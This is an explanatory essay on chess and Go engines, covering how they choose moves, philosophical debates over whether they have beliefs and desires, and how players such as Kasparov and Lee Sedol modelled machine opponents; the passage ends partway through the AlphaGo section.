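# Chess and Go as tests of whether people can understand a non-human intelligence

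## Why are chess and Go used to study how people read a machine's mind?

Computers now play chess and Go far better than any person does. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Players call such programs engines, and they now train with them, prepare against them and use them to settle arguments over old games. They also talk about engines much as they talk about each other, saying that an engine sees a threat, thinks White is better, wants to trade queens or plans to push a pawn. Press and Golubev (2026) point out in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* that an engine's evaluation shows a player which move the engine prefers but not the chess ideas behind the preference. People therefore guess at the engine's reasons, and chess and Go are among the few areas where researchers can check some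 of those guesses.

### The two games

In chess, each side starts with sixteen pieces of six kinds on a board of 64 squares, and the players take turns to move. The aim is checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that the opponent cannot stop. Both players can see the whole board, and chance plays no part in the rules. A game ends in a win for one side or in a draw, for instance when the same position occurs three times. Draws are frequent among strong players, and many experts believe that perfect play by both sides would lead to one. According to ITPro's *‘A definitive preview of the AI era’*, a player has about 35 moves to choose from in a typical position.

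Go players place black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, 19 lines by 19 in the full game. Stones never move once placed, but a player who surrounds enemy stones captures them and removes them from the board. The aim is to control more of the board than the opponent. At the end, each player scores one point for every intersection they occupy or surround, and the second player receives compensation called komi, typically 7.5 points (Wu, 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). The half point rules out a tie. As in chess, there is no hidden information or chance. A player has around 250 possible moves per turn. A weaker player can take a handicap, which means starting with extra stones on the board.

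Chess and Go hide nothing from the players, so a person and an engine that disagree about a position are working from the same facts. Their disagreement must come from how they represent the board, how far ahead they look, or how they judge the positions they find.

### Theory of mind, and four words for its parts

Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict another agent's behavior by attributing mental states to it. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) reports that infants already understand that others have goals and beliefs, and gives the example of a child watching an expert play an unfamiliar video game. The child infers that the figure on the screen seeks rewards and avoids punishment, and from this works out which objects are good and which are bad. Someone who studies an engine's games to improve their own chess is doing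 something similar, learning about the game by making guesses about the player.

Four mental terms carry most of the load when people talk about engines:

- Perception is the information about the board that reaches the player, and the form in which the player represents it.
- Belief is what the player takes to be true of a position, above all who is winning and why.
- Desire is the outcome that the player's choices serve.
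- Intention is a future course of play that the player has settled on and that shapes the present move.

In an everyday example, a woman goes to the hall cupboard for her umbrella after her son has taken it to school. She saw it there last night and did not see him leave with it (perception), so she believes it is still there (belief). She wants to stay dry (desire) and plans to walk to the station (intention). A neighbour who knows these four things can predict that she will open the cupboard, even though the umbrella is gone.

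Suppose a chess player leaves a knight where an enemy bishop can capture it without being recaptured. She may have overlooked the bishop. She may have seen it and judged that the capture would expose the enemy king to an attack worth more than a knight. She may need only a draw and be giving up the knight to reach an endgame she knows is drawn. Or she may have decided three moves ago to bring a rook across the board and still be following that plan. The move is the same in each case, but the explanations lead to different predictions about what she will do next. If the bishop takes the knight, the player who had calculated an attack will launch it at once, while the player who overlooked the bishop will have nothing ready.

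A human player can at least answer questions afterwards. With an engine, people disagree about whether the four words name anything inside the machine or belong only to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, the practice of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Either way, it helps to know what the machine does between the opponent's move and its own.

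### The older way of choosing a move

According to Press and Golubev, computer chess has followed one basic scheme throughout its history, starting with the mathematician Claude Shannon in 1950. The engine searches possible continuations, evaluates the positions at the end of them, and plays the move whose continuation looks best.

In Deep Blue the evaluation was a formula that people wrote. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017) sets it out as a weighted sum:

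$$V = \theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2 + \dots + \theta_K x_K$$

Each $x$ is a feature of the position and each $\theta$ is the weight of that feature. The most familiar features are the pieces. A typical chess formula gives 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, so a side with a rook and two pawns against a bishop and a knight has 7 points against 6. Other features include the safety of the king and the arrangement of the pawns. Several grandmasters (players with the highest title in chess) advised the Deep Blue team.

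The engine looks ahead by playing out its own move, the opponent's reply, its own next move and so on to some depth, then scoring the positions it reaches. It works backwards from those scores using a procedure called minimax, which assumes that the engine will choose its best move on each of its turns and that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the engine. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning avoids much of this work. Suppose the engine has found one move that keeps the game level, and then finds that a second move lets the opponent win a rook for nothing. It can drop the second move without examining the opponent's other replies, because that one reply already makes the move worse than the first.

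*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists the refinements that a strong program of this type adds. These include a stored book of openings, tables of solved endgames, and a search that plays out pending captures and checks before applying the formula, which is reliable only in quiet positions.

A person can read such an evaluation line by line and see which feature produced which part of the score, but cannot follow the search, because it covers too many positions. Stockfish, the leading program of this type when Silver and colleagues wrote, examined about 70 million positions per second.

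Nobody found a comparable formula for Go. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), the game is so subtle that no scientist could write down rules of thumb that worked, and the knowledge had to come from machine learning.

### The AlphaZero way

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, replaces the written formula with a neural network. The network takes in the board position $s$ and returns two things:

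$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's adjustable parameters. The first output, $\mathbf{p}$, is the policy, which gives each legal move a probability of being chosen. The second output, $v$, is the network's estimate of how the game will end, called the value. It ranges from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Go players usually see the value as a win rate. With no draws, a value of 0.30 converts to $(0.30 + 1)/2$, or a 65% chance of winning.

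The engine could simply play the move with the highest policy probability. It plays much better if it searches first, and the method is Monte Carlo tree search. It builds up a tree of possible continuations through many short runs, called playouts or simulations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each run into four phases:

1. Selection: starting from the current position, follow the most promising move at each step until the line leaves the part of the tree already built.
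2. Expansion: add the new position to the tree.
3. Evaluation: ask the network for the value of the new position.
4. Backup: carry that value back along the line and update the averages of the moves that led there.

The selection phase needs a definition of "promising". Wu gives the rule that KataGo, his Go engine, uses. At each step the search picks the move $m$ with the highest score:

$$\text{score}_m = V_m + k \, P_m \, \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n_m}$$

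$V_m$ is the average evaluation of all the positions searched after move $m$. $P_m$ is the probability that the policy gives the move. $n_m$ is the number of playouts through it so far, and $N$ is the number through all the candidate moves together. The constant $k$, which is 1.1 in KataGo, sets the weight given to exploration. The first term favours moves that have led to good positions. The second favours moves that have a high policy probability but few playouts, and it shrinks as a move gets more playouts.

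Take a made-up position with two legal moves, A and B, after 100 playouts. The policy gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2. The search has sent 91 playouts through A, with an average value of 0.30, and 9 through B, with an average of 0.25. The square root of 100 is 10, so:

- A scores $0.30 + 1.1 \times 0.8 \times 10/92 = 0.396$
- B scores $0.25 + 1.1 \times 0.2 \times 10/10 = 0.470$

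The next playout goes to B because the search has explored it so little, even though A has the better average and a higher probability from the policy. Suppose this playout finds a strong reply, and the network values the new position at −0.75. B's average over ten positions then drops to 0.15, its score falls to about 0.351, and the search goes back to A.

When AlphaZero reaches its limit on time or playouts, it plays the move with the most playouts, here A. Choosing the move with the most playouts at each later position gives the principal variation, the engine's estimate of best play for both sides. Analysis programs display this line, and many players read it as the engine's plan.

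AlphaZero's search also handles evaluation errors differently from minimax. Silver and colleagues explain that a neural network makes stray errors, and that minimax carries the largest of them to the top of the tree. AlphaZero averages over many positions, so the errors tend to cancel out. The network is far slower to run than a written formula, so AlphaZero examined only about 80 thousand chess positions per second, while Stockfish examined nearly nine hundred times as many. AlphaZero made up for this by concentrating on fewer, better-chosen lines.

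### Learning without human games

The network's knowledge comes from self-play. AlphaZero began with random parameters and the rules, and with no human games at all. It played both sides of every game, running 800 simulations before each move, and after each game the training procedure adjusted the network to reduce this quantity:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

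The first term compares the value $v$ with the result $z$, which is −1, 0 or +1. If the network gave a position 0.30 and the player to move went on to win, the error is $(1 - 0.30)^2 = 0.49$; after a loss it is 1.69. The second term pulls the policy $\mathbf{p}$ towards $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the share of playouts the search gave each move. The last term, with its constant $c$, only keeps the parameters from growing too large. Search usually finds better moves than the policy alone, so the policy can keep learning from it, and a better policy improves the next search.

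AlphaZero trained on 44 million games over nine hours for chess, and 21 million games over 34 hours for Go, using thousands of Google's specialised chips. It then played 100 chess games against Stockfish at a minute per move, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none.

### Which engines matter, and how strong they are

Deep Blue ran on custom-built hardware and is no longer in use. Stockfish is free, open source and still the standard tool of chess players, but it only partly fits the older pattern of alpha-beta search with a hand-written evaluation formula. In August 2020 its developers kept the search but added a small neural network as an alternative to the formula. They removed the formula altogether in version 16.1, released in February 2024. The newest release, Stockfish 19, learned to evaluate positions from hundreds of billions of examples scored by a network from another engine, Leela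 Chess Zero.

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open project that uses AlphaZero's method for chess. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied a version built as a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. This version handles each of the 64 squares as a separate unit. They call Leela the strongest neural chess engine. Leela is 13 rating points behind Stockfish 18, within the margin of error, on one list for chess with shuffled starting positions in Banks (2026), *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*.

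AlphaGo was the first of these Go engines. Unlike its successors, it had separate networks for policy and value, and it learned from human games before playing against versions of itself. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, and AlphaZero then extended the method to chess and to shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. Players could never install DeepMind's engines at home, but Go players could install KataGo. Wu trained it from random play in 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, using about a fiftieth of the computation of a comparable Facebook project, and published the code and the trained networks. KataGo shows players its predictions of the final score and who will own each point of the board, as well as who will win.

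Elo ratings measure strength in chess. On the usual scale, a player rated $d$ points above an opponent can expect to score $1/(1 + 10^{-d/400})$ points per game. Magnus Carlsen led the world list of December 2026 with 2804, according to Report's *FIDE reytinqi* (2026). Computer Chess Index (2026) rates Stockfish 18 between 3553 and 3665, depending on the time each side has. Taken at face value, these ratings imply that Carlsen would score about one point in 100 games against Stockfish.

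These ratings should not be taken quite at face value. Engine lists rate engines against other engines, so their scale isn't tied to the human one, and Rebel, in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, rates the same version of Stockfish at 3804. The size of the gap between engines and humans is uncertain, but there is certainly a gap. Stockfish's developers describe version 18 as stronger than any human, even on old or cheap hardware.

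In Go, the handicap gives a more direct measure. When Shin Jinseo, the strongest professional, played an official match against KataGo in 2026, he received two stones and a time advantage. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that these terms were meant to give both sides a roughly equal chance.

### What makes the games convenient

A game record contains everything the player did. Silver and colleagues printed ten of AlphaZero's games against Stockfish as plain lists of moves, one of them 117 moves long, and anybody with a board can replay them. A researcher can also return an engine to any position, remove one pawn and see whether its move changes. The researcher can reset the engine so that the first attempt doesn't affect the second, which isn't possible with a human opponent. Because people and engines play by the same rules, a person who finds an engine's move baffling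 still knows exactly which moves were legal and what each would have done to the board.

The machine's aim is also known, at least in the sense that its trainers wrote it down. AlphaZero's training rewarded only the result of the game, whereas a human player may be protecting a tournament lead, avoiding an opponent's favourite opening or showing off. The exact target varies between engines. AlphaGo Zero estimated the chance of winning, while AlphaZero estimated the expected result, with draws counted as zero. A written target doesn't settle what a trained network's choices actually serve, but few studies of human or animal minds can start from one. The drawback is that a board game leaves out much of what minds do elsewhere.

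Training without human examples matters for a different reason. If an engine learned from master games and then played like a master, the similarity would prove little. AlphaZero saw no human games, yet during training it found all twelve of the most popular human openings and played them frequently. This is some evidence that those openings reflect something about chess itself and not only human habit. AlphaGo can't provide the same kind of evidence because it learned from human games. KataGo can, with the small reservation that Wu gave its network some inputs specific to Go, though no human strategy.

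Finally, researchers can examine what happens inside the machine. With Leela or KataGo, they can record the policy before any search begins, watch the playouts shift from one move to another, and examine the network's activity. They can also find out which move the network would choose if its computation stopped partway through, which they can't do with a grandmaster. Sandmann and colleagues did this for each of the 15 layers of Leela's network, without search, and had the resulting players compete against each other. The players' ratings rose from 351 for the raw input to 2268 for the full network, with most of the gain in the last few layers.

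## Does a game engine have beliefs and desires, or do we only talk as if it did?

Chess players said chess computers wanted things long before anyone could look inside a neural network. Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about whether such remarks are true or merely useful, and the chess computer was one of their earliest examples.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagined a person playing against a chess computer and trying to predict its next move. He described three strategies for doing this, which he called stances.

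An opponent who takes the physical stance predicts the machine's move from its physical state and the laws of nature, tracing the effects of each input through the circuits. This would work in principle, but there are far too many variables for anyone to do it. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that an unplugged computer won't reply.

From the design stance, the machine's opponent predicts its move by following its program, without needing to know the state of its hardware. A programmer may treat a whole routine for generating moves as one part, while an engineer may go down to single switches, but both assume that each part works as designed. The design stance therefore fails when something breaks. It also fails when the program is too complicated to follow, and Dennett thought that the best chess programs were already too complicated even for their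 designers.

An opponent who takes the intentional stance ignores the program and asks what the most rational move would be, given the machine's goals, the rules and the information it has. Suppose a pawn attacks the machine's queen. The machine has information about the pawn's position, and winning is much harder without a queen, so it will probably move the queen. The opponent can make this prediction in a second. Predicting the move from the design stance would take much longer, because a person who checked one position per second would need more than two years to follow one second of the search that Stockfish ran in 2017.

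This faster kind of prediction can also go wrong in more ways. The machine's design may have a flaw. The opponent may be mistaken about its goals or its information. Several moves may be equally good, or the opponent may not play well enough to find the best one. Dennett called such predictions precarious, but they came true often enough to be useful, which he credited to the programmers of his day.

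He also noticed how reluctant people are to give up the assumption of rationality. When somebody acts unexpectedly, we first suppose that they missed some information or wanted something else. Chess players treat engines the same way. If Stockfish leaves its queen where a pawn can take it, a sensible opponent looks for a hidden checkmate before suspecting a bug.

In this scheme, the machine's information serves as its beliefs and its goals serve as its desires. Dennett defines an intentional system as anything whose behaviour we can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, which leaves open whether it really has any. We could call these beliefs and desires "Intentional whatnots" and make the same predictions. A person can also switch between stances, taking the intentional stance as the machine's opponent, the design stance when rewriting its program and the physical stance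 when repairing it.

We can have reason to assume that something very unlike a person is rational if we know what process shaped its behaviour. Dennett imagined travellers who find creatures on a distant planet. If the creatures evolved by natural selection, the travellers can expect them to act in ways that suit their needs, and so can start ascribing beliefs and desires to them. Self-play training similarly adjusted AlphaZero's network towards moves that win, so even someone who knows nothing about neural networks has reason to expect it to play moves that help it win.

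Dennett admitted that the intentional stance is anthropomorphism, but he thought it an innocent kind, because it attributes only rationality, perception and action to the engine, not human hopes, foibles or pleasures. Players often go further and call an engine's move greedy or brave, but the intentional stance gives no grounds for those descriptions.

### A preference that nobody wrote down

Dennett later gave an example that philosophers still discuss. The designer of one chess program had complained that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful because an opponent who accepted it could plan to chase the queen with less valuable pieces. Yet the rival program's code contained no line like "get the queen out early".

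An older kind of evaluation formula could produce this behavior. Suppose the formula gives a small bonus for every square to which a piece can move. After each side has advanced its king's pawn two squares, White's queen can reach 4 squares. If it moves to h5, it can reach 13. Few other moves add nearly as much, so a program with a large enough bonus and a shallow search will bring its queen out, even though the programmer's rule was about mobility in general.

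When we say a game engine believes or wants something, we are describing a regularity in its play, not a sentence stored in its memory. There is even less to find in AlphaZero's code, because nobody wrote its evaluation function.

Dennett did not think an explanation of this sort was complete. A theorist who says that one part of a system sends a message to another assumes that the receiving part can understand it. Dennett called this taking out a loan of intelligence, which the theorist repays by showing how parts that understand nothing could do the work. Saying "the network tells the search that White is better" relies on this assumption, but in AlphaZero's case it is easy to replace with a literal description. The network returns a number, and the search includes it in an average. Explaining how the network arrives at a good number is a larger task, and nobody has fully done it.

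### When may we say that a machine believes something?

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, approached the question as an engineer and asked when such talk is appropriate. His draft *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1976) sets two standards. Ascribing a belief or a want to a machine is *legitimate* when it gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is *useful* when it helps us understand the machine's structure or behaviour, or helps us repair or improve the machine.

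Ascribing beliefs or desires to a machine can be legitimate but hardly worthwhile. McCarthy was willing to say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold, but anyone can find out how a thermostat works, so the word "believes" saves little effort. He thought that ascribing such qualities was most straightforward for machines whose structure we know, but most useful for things whose structure we know very incompletely.

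Modern engines are among the machines whose structure is only partly understood, which makes it harder to judge whether ascribing beliefs to them is legitimate. If we say that a grandmaster "thinks Black is worse", we imply that she would rather have White, that she would be happy to accept a draw with Black, and that she could give a reason. If we say the same of Leela, we imply that it gives Black's position a low value and chooses moves accordingly, but not that it could give a reason. The sentence therefore only partly meets McCarthy's test, which is that it express the same information about a machine as it does about a person. This would not have troubled McCarthy, who ascribed mental qualities one at a time and declined to answer objections that a machine must also do some further thing before it can have any.

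He saw reasons for talking of beliefs even when we have the whole program. The machine's state at a given moment is usually hard to observe directly, and simulating the machine together with its surroundings may be far too slow. Ascribing beliefs may also support a general statement about the machine's behaviour, such as the remark about the queen, that no finite number of simulations could establish. McCarthy goes further in his later version (1979), holding that we sometimes need to ascribe mental qualities to express what we know about a machine's state.

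The draft also proposes a definition. Let $B$ be a way of assigning beliefs to a machine, so that $B(s, p)$ means that the machine, in state $s$, has the belief $p$. Many such assignments are possible, and most are silly. A reasonably good one keeps the beliefs fairly consistent, changes them sensibly as new information arrives, and makes the machine's behaviour come out as a rational way of pursuing its goals. Then:

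$$\text{the machine believes } p \text{ in state } s \iff B(s,p) \text{ holds for every reasonably good } B$$

Suppose an engine turns down a chance to repeat the position and draw. We could assign it the belief that it is winning, or we could assign it a strong dislike of draws and the belief that the game is level. If both assignments are reasonably good, the definition doesn't let us say that the engine believes it is winning, because only one of them includes that belief.

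Dennett described the same difficulty using the example of a man standing under a tree. Standing there is a sign that the man believes it is raining only if he wants to stay dry, and we have to infer that desire from his behaviour too. Researchers have since proved that we can't determine an agent's goals from its behaviour alone. With an engine we can at least collect more evidence, for instance by offering it a draw in clearly equal positions.

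### Is prediction enough?

Realists about the mind object that even if attributing beliefs to a thing helps us predict its behavior, this does not show that it has them. On their view, a thing either has a belief or lacks it, regardless of whether it is convenient to say so.

The tables of solved endgames that many chess programs use are a good test case. They store the result of perfect play for every position with few enough pieces, so a program that consults them will win every ending that can be won. We can easily predict this from the intentional stance, by assuming that the program wants checkmate and knows how to get it. But the program only looks up an entry, so a realist will say that it wants nothing and knows nothing, even though the assumption predicts its play well.

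The philosopher John Searle argued more generally that running a program can't be enough for having a mind. In his view, a program handles symbols by their form alone, which does not produce meaning, whereas minds have states that mean something. By this argument, AlphaZero only multiplies numbers, and it is the people using it who take those numbers to stand for pieces and squares.

Dennett replied to the realists in *Real Patterns* (1991), where he compared beliefs to centres of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity is not one of its parts, but it helps us predict when the chair will tip over. He contrasted this with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he had ever lost, which is also exactly defined but useless. Dennett thought that centres of gravity and beliefs both deserve to count as real because they are useful in our theories.

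The essay also gives a chess example. In the Game of Life, a simple mathematical world, each cell of a grid switches on or off according to the state of its neighbours. One can build a computer out of these cells, and the computer can play chess. An observer who never noticed the chess could still predict the grid cell by cell, at enormous length, but would miss a pattern that was there. An observer who noticed it could predict much of the grid's behaviour in a few words, by working out good moves.

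This is a good answer to the charge that talk of an engine's beliefs is arbitrary. But it won't satisfy a realist in the case of the endgame table, which produces the same pattern of moves as a player who works everything out. Dennett conceded in 1971 that the success of an intentional prediction neither confirms nor disconfirms any particular picture of the system's design. So we can't use the stance to tell whether an engine judges positions or retrieves answers. We need evidence from inside the machine, and *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports strong signs that AlphaZero contains concepts people can understand.

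### What could an engine's states mean?

Searle's argument raises a further question. If an engine has a state that we describe as "White is better", what makes that state about White, or about chess at all?

In their 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever approach the question through externalism, the view that the meaning of words and thoughts depends partly on their history and surroundings. For example, the name "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because a chain of uses leads back to him, even if a speaker has most of the facts about him wrong. They argue that an AI system's states similarly get their content from its training and surroundings, not from its code.

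AlphaZero's value output suits the externalist account well. A number such as 0.30 is not in itself about chess, but training compared millions of such numbers with the results of chess games and corrected the network each time. On an externalist view, this history can make 0.30 a forecast of a game's result. An externalist can therefore agree with Searle that code alone means nothing, but argue that an engine also has a training history that can give its outputs meaning.

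A follow-up, *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), warns that not just any fact about a thing can give it content. Its example is a man who insists, based on where the quartz crystals lie in his pet rock, that the rock is saying it is snowing. We can reject his theory because the position of the crystals has nothing to do with whether a statement is true or false. An engine's training is a better basis for content because it ties each of the engine's numbers to something that makes the number right or wrong. The paper also holds that AI systems plausibly lack beliefs and desires, even though their states may have content. On that view, Leela could represent Black's position as worse without believing that it is.

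The follow-up's main proposal concerns *alien content*, meaning content that human beings do not or cannot express. It considers it highly plausible that sophisticated AI systems have such content. The example it opens with is a chess engine that doesn't regard being several pawns behind as bad if it has more space on the board. (It names AlphaGo, but the engine that played chess was AlphaZero.)

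This is a poor example of alien content, because the sentence is in plain English and any club player understands it. Human players gave up pawns for space long before computers did. The sentence might still be an accurate account of the engine's state if the engine is like Deep Blue, whose formula has separate terms for pawns and for other advantages, so that one can read off how much space makes up for a pawn. But AlphaZero's network returns a single number, and "space" is a word people add when they interpret it.

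Imagine two positions in which White is two pawns down and has the same advantage in space, but the engine evaluates one at +0.10 and the other at −0.60. Its evaluation must depend on something this description leaves out. If players study the positions and find that the difference is the safety of White's king, then the content was human and the description was just incomplete. If they find nothing, the engine may be responding to a feature that people have no word for yet, or to one that no person could ever grasp. The definition of alien content covers both cases, but in the first, players could still invent a word. The failure to find a description so far is therefore only weak evidence that there is none.

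Players could name the missing feature without understanding it. The follow-up discusses a made-up word, "gloobish", which means having whatever feature an AI system picks out when its red light flashes. People could start using the word today, but they would learn nothing about the feature, just as someone can quote a line of Greek without knowing Greek. For "gloobish" to become a proper word of ours, we would need to defer to the AI as we defer to experts. It isn't clear that we can, since deferring to an expert may involve respect for someone who knows more than we do, and an AI may not know things in that sense.

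### Predicting a stronger player

The intentional stance has a more practical weakness, which Dennett mentioned in passing in 1971. A person can predict a rational player's move only by working out what the rational move is, which they can't do when the player is stronger than they are.

Anyone who could predict Stockfish's move in every position could play those moves and be as strong as Stockfish. Nobody is that strong, so nobody can reliably predict its moves across all positions. People can still predict easy ones, such as a forced reply or an obvious recapture, and even a beginner can say that Stockfish won't allow checkmate on the next move if it can avoid it.

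The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has pointed out that we can predict the result of a game without predicting the moves. A weak player playing Garry Kasparov, the world champion whom Deep Blue beat, can be almost certain that Kasparov will win despite having little idea where he will move.

The Elo formula gives a player rated 700 points above an opponent an expected score of $1/(1 + 10^{-700/400})$, or about 0.98 points per game. Over 100 games, that means 96 or 97 wins and a few draws if the weaker player never wins. The formula depends only on the difference between the two ratings, so the answer would be the same for Go.

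Predicting the moves of even one game is much harder. Suppose someone guesses each of the engine's moves correctly nine times out of ten, far better than most players could manage. If the guesses are independent, the chance of getting every move right in a 40-move game is $0.9^{40}$, or about 1.5%. The result is much easier to predict because a very large number of different games end with the stronger player winning.

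Against a much stronger engine, only part of the intentional stance still works. We can reliably ascribe the goal of winning to the engine, but we can't use that goal to predict its next move.

A person can usually predict Stockfish's move by running a second copy with the same settings and the same amount of search. This uses the design stance, with a machine doing the calculation, and the person may still have no idea why the move is good.

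## How do players build a model of a machine opponent?

A player who cannot consult a second copy of the engine during a game must predict its moves from what she has seen it do. One way is to ask what she would do in its place. Philosophers call this simulation, and people often use it to predict each other. The player does not need to know how her opponent works, because she uses her own mind as the model, but the method works only if the two minds are alike.

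The other way is to learn rules about how the engine behaves, as a naturalist does with an unfamiliar animal. A player might learn, for example, that the engine grabs pawns, never misses a short checkmate, and plays without a clear plan when pawns block the centre. Such rules don't assume that the engine resembles a person, but they take many games to learn, and a new version of the program can suddenly make them false.

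### How often do people and engines choose the same move?

Simulation would work well if people and engines usually picked the same moves. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, measured how often they do. They took games from the chess site Lichess and sorted them into nine groups by the players' ratings, from 1100 to 1900 (the site average is 1525). They left out the first few moves, which players often memorise, and moves made with almost no time left, leaving about 500,000 positions per group. They then compared each engine's move in these positions with the one the person had played.

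Stockfish chose the same move as the human player in 33% to 41% of positions, depending on how far ahead it searched. Players rated around 1900 who predicted Stockfish by simulation, asking what they would play themselves, would therefore have been right about 41% of the time at best, including on easy moves.

A weakened chess engine makes different mistakes from a person at the same level. Chess sites usually weaken Stockfish by limiting how far ahead it searches. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested 15 such versions, and all of them matched the moves of strong players better than those of weak ones. The strongest version was the best predictor even of fairly weak players, though it played far better than they did.

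Many commentators had called AlphaZero's style more human, and Leela, which uses the same method, did choose the same moves as people more often, up to 46% of the time. But it didn't resemble players of any particular strength. One version matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then built Maia, which uses the same kind of network as Leela but learns from human games. They trained nine versions to predict a person's next move, each on 12 million games by players in one rating group. Maia's accuracy ranged from 46% to about 53%, and each version did best on players close to the rating it had trained on. Maia also predicted large mistakes better than Leela did.

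Maia's design shows two ways human choices differ from an engine's. Adding search, which makes engines much stronger, made Maia's predictions of human moves 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate. Showing the network the last six moves by each side made the predictions about 3 points more accurate, so what people play depends partly on how they reached the position.

Any two versions of Maia chose the same move in 65% to 79% of positions, but each matched the deepest-searching Stockfish in only 42% to 46%. Weak and strong club players therefore typically choose moves more like each other's than like Stockfish's.

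In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained the newest version, Maia-3, on fast games from Lichess. It predicted 57.1% of human moves in a test of 884,049 positions, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia and 52.0% for Maia-2. *Matilda* (2026) describes Maia-3 as the most accurate predictor of human chess moves so far, and a version of KataGo that imitates people as its counterpart in Go. No predictor could get every move right, because two people with the same rating often play different moves in the same position.

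### Kasparov and Deep Blue

In a 1996 essay for *Time*, written after his first match with Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov described how simulation misled him. In the opening game, the machine pushed a pawn to a square where he could capture it. Kasparov might have offered the same sacrifice himself to open up his opponent's position, and he sensed a new kind of intelligence. He later learned that Deep Blue had calculated that it would win the pawn back six moves later, so the move was not a sacrifice for the machine. Kasparov won the match 4–2, partly by choosing positions that gave the machine nothing definite to calculate.

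Garry Kasparov lost the 1997 rematch against Deep Blue by 3½ points to 2½. In three of the six games, he drew conclusions about the machine from particular moves.

Kasparov won the first game. On move 44, in a hopeless position, Deep Blue made an apparently pointless rook move, and it resigned a move later. Kasparov and his assistants looked for a reason and found that the more natural move would also have lost, to a checkmate more than twenty moves away. They concluded that the machine had seen that far ahead.

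The statistician Nate Silver gave a different explanation in his 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise*. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, told him that the program had failed to settle on a move, so a safety routine picked one at random. Campbell's team had seen the same fault in a test game earlier that year and thought they had fixed it.

The fault is fairly certain to have occurred, because Campbell helped build the machine and remembered the details, though he was speaking fifteen years later. The fault's effect on Kasparov is much less certain. Campbell said only that it may have led Kasparov to misjudge what Deep Blue could do, and Kasparov has denied that the move unsettled him. The popular story that a bug frightened the world champion into losing the match goes well beyond this evidence.

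In the second game Deep Blue had a chance to win two pawns with its queen, and Kasparov expected it to take them, as earlier programs would have. Instead it made two quiet moves that left him with no counterplay. He had underestimated its judgement, which now looked to him like that of a strong human player. He then overestimated its calculation and resigned. His assistants told him the next day that he could probably have forced a draw. Kasparov explained that he had been so impressed by the machine's play that he didn't think he could escape. After the game he asked to see its records and hinted that a person had intervened, which IBM denied.

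In the last game Kasparov played an opening that allowed White to sacrifice a knight. Engines of the time usually avoided such sacrifices because the reward came too slowly for their search to find it. Deep Blue made the sacrifice immediately and won in 19 moves. Kasparov's rule about how engines search may well have been right, but Deep Blue took this move from its stored book of openings, where the IBM team had put it. Miguel Illescas, a grandmaster on the team, said in 2009 that they had added it on the morning of the game.

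### Anti-computer chess

Other players also looked for positions that engines handled badly, and by the early 2000s this was a recognised style called anti-computer chess. Players tried to keep the position closed, with the pawns blocking each other, and to prepare a slow plan behind them.

This worked because older engines chose moves by searching a limited number of moves ahead and scoring the positions they reached. Suppose an engine searches 14 moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, and its opponent needs 15 moves of their own to bring the pieces across and break through. Counting both sides' moves, the breakthrough is about 30 moves away. Every line the engine examines ends before then, in a quiet position that its formula scores as level, so it rates a useful defensive move no higher than shuffling a bishop back and forth. A person can see the attack coming without calculating the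 whole sequence.

Kasparov won a game this way in 2003 against an engine called X3D Fritz. The pawns blocked the centre, Fritz moved its pieces aimlessly, and Kasparov advanced on the other side of the board. Hikaru Nakamura took the approach further in 2008, in a fast online game against Rybka, then the leading engine. He closed the position completely and waited. A player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Rybka had more material and scored the position in its favour, so it avoided the draw by giving some of that material away. Nakamura won after 271 moves.

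Games like this had become rare by then. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg date clearly superhuman chess to 2005, when the engine Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the ten best players in the world, by 5½ points to ½. A year later the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, lost 4–2 to Deep Fritz. Faster hardware and better pruning let engines search much further ahead, so a plan had to unfold even more slowly for them to miss it. The player also has to keep the position closed for the whole game, because once it opens up they must calculate against the machine.

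Neural networks later dealt with the evaluation problem. A network trained on the results of finished games can learn to rate a closed position as bad because such positions tend to end in defeat, even when the defeat is too many moves away for its search to find. Anti-computer players had correctly identified a weakness in the engines they studied, but it was specific to one way of building an engine.

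### Lee Sedol and AlphaGo

Lee Sedol had very little information about AlphaGo when he played it in Seoul in March 2016. DeepMind had published the games from AlphaGo's win over the European champion, Fan Hui, the previous October. Lee judged from those games that AlphaGo was well below his level, and predicted that he would win the five-game match 5–0 or 4–1. But AlphaGo had trained for another five months since then. It won the first game, and Lee said he hadn't expected it to play so well.

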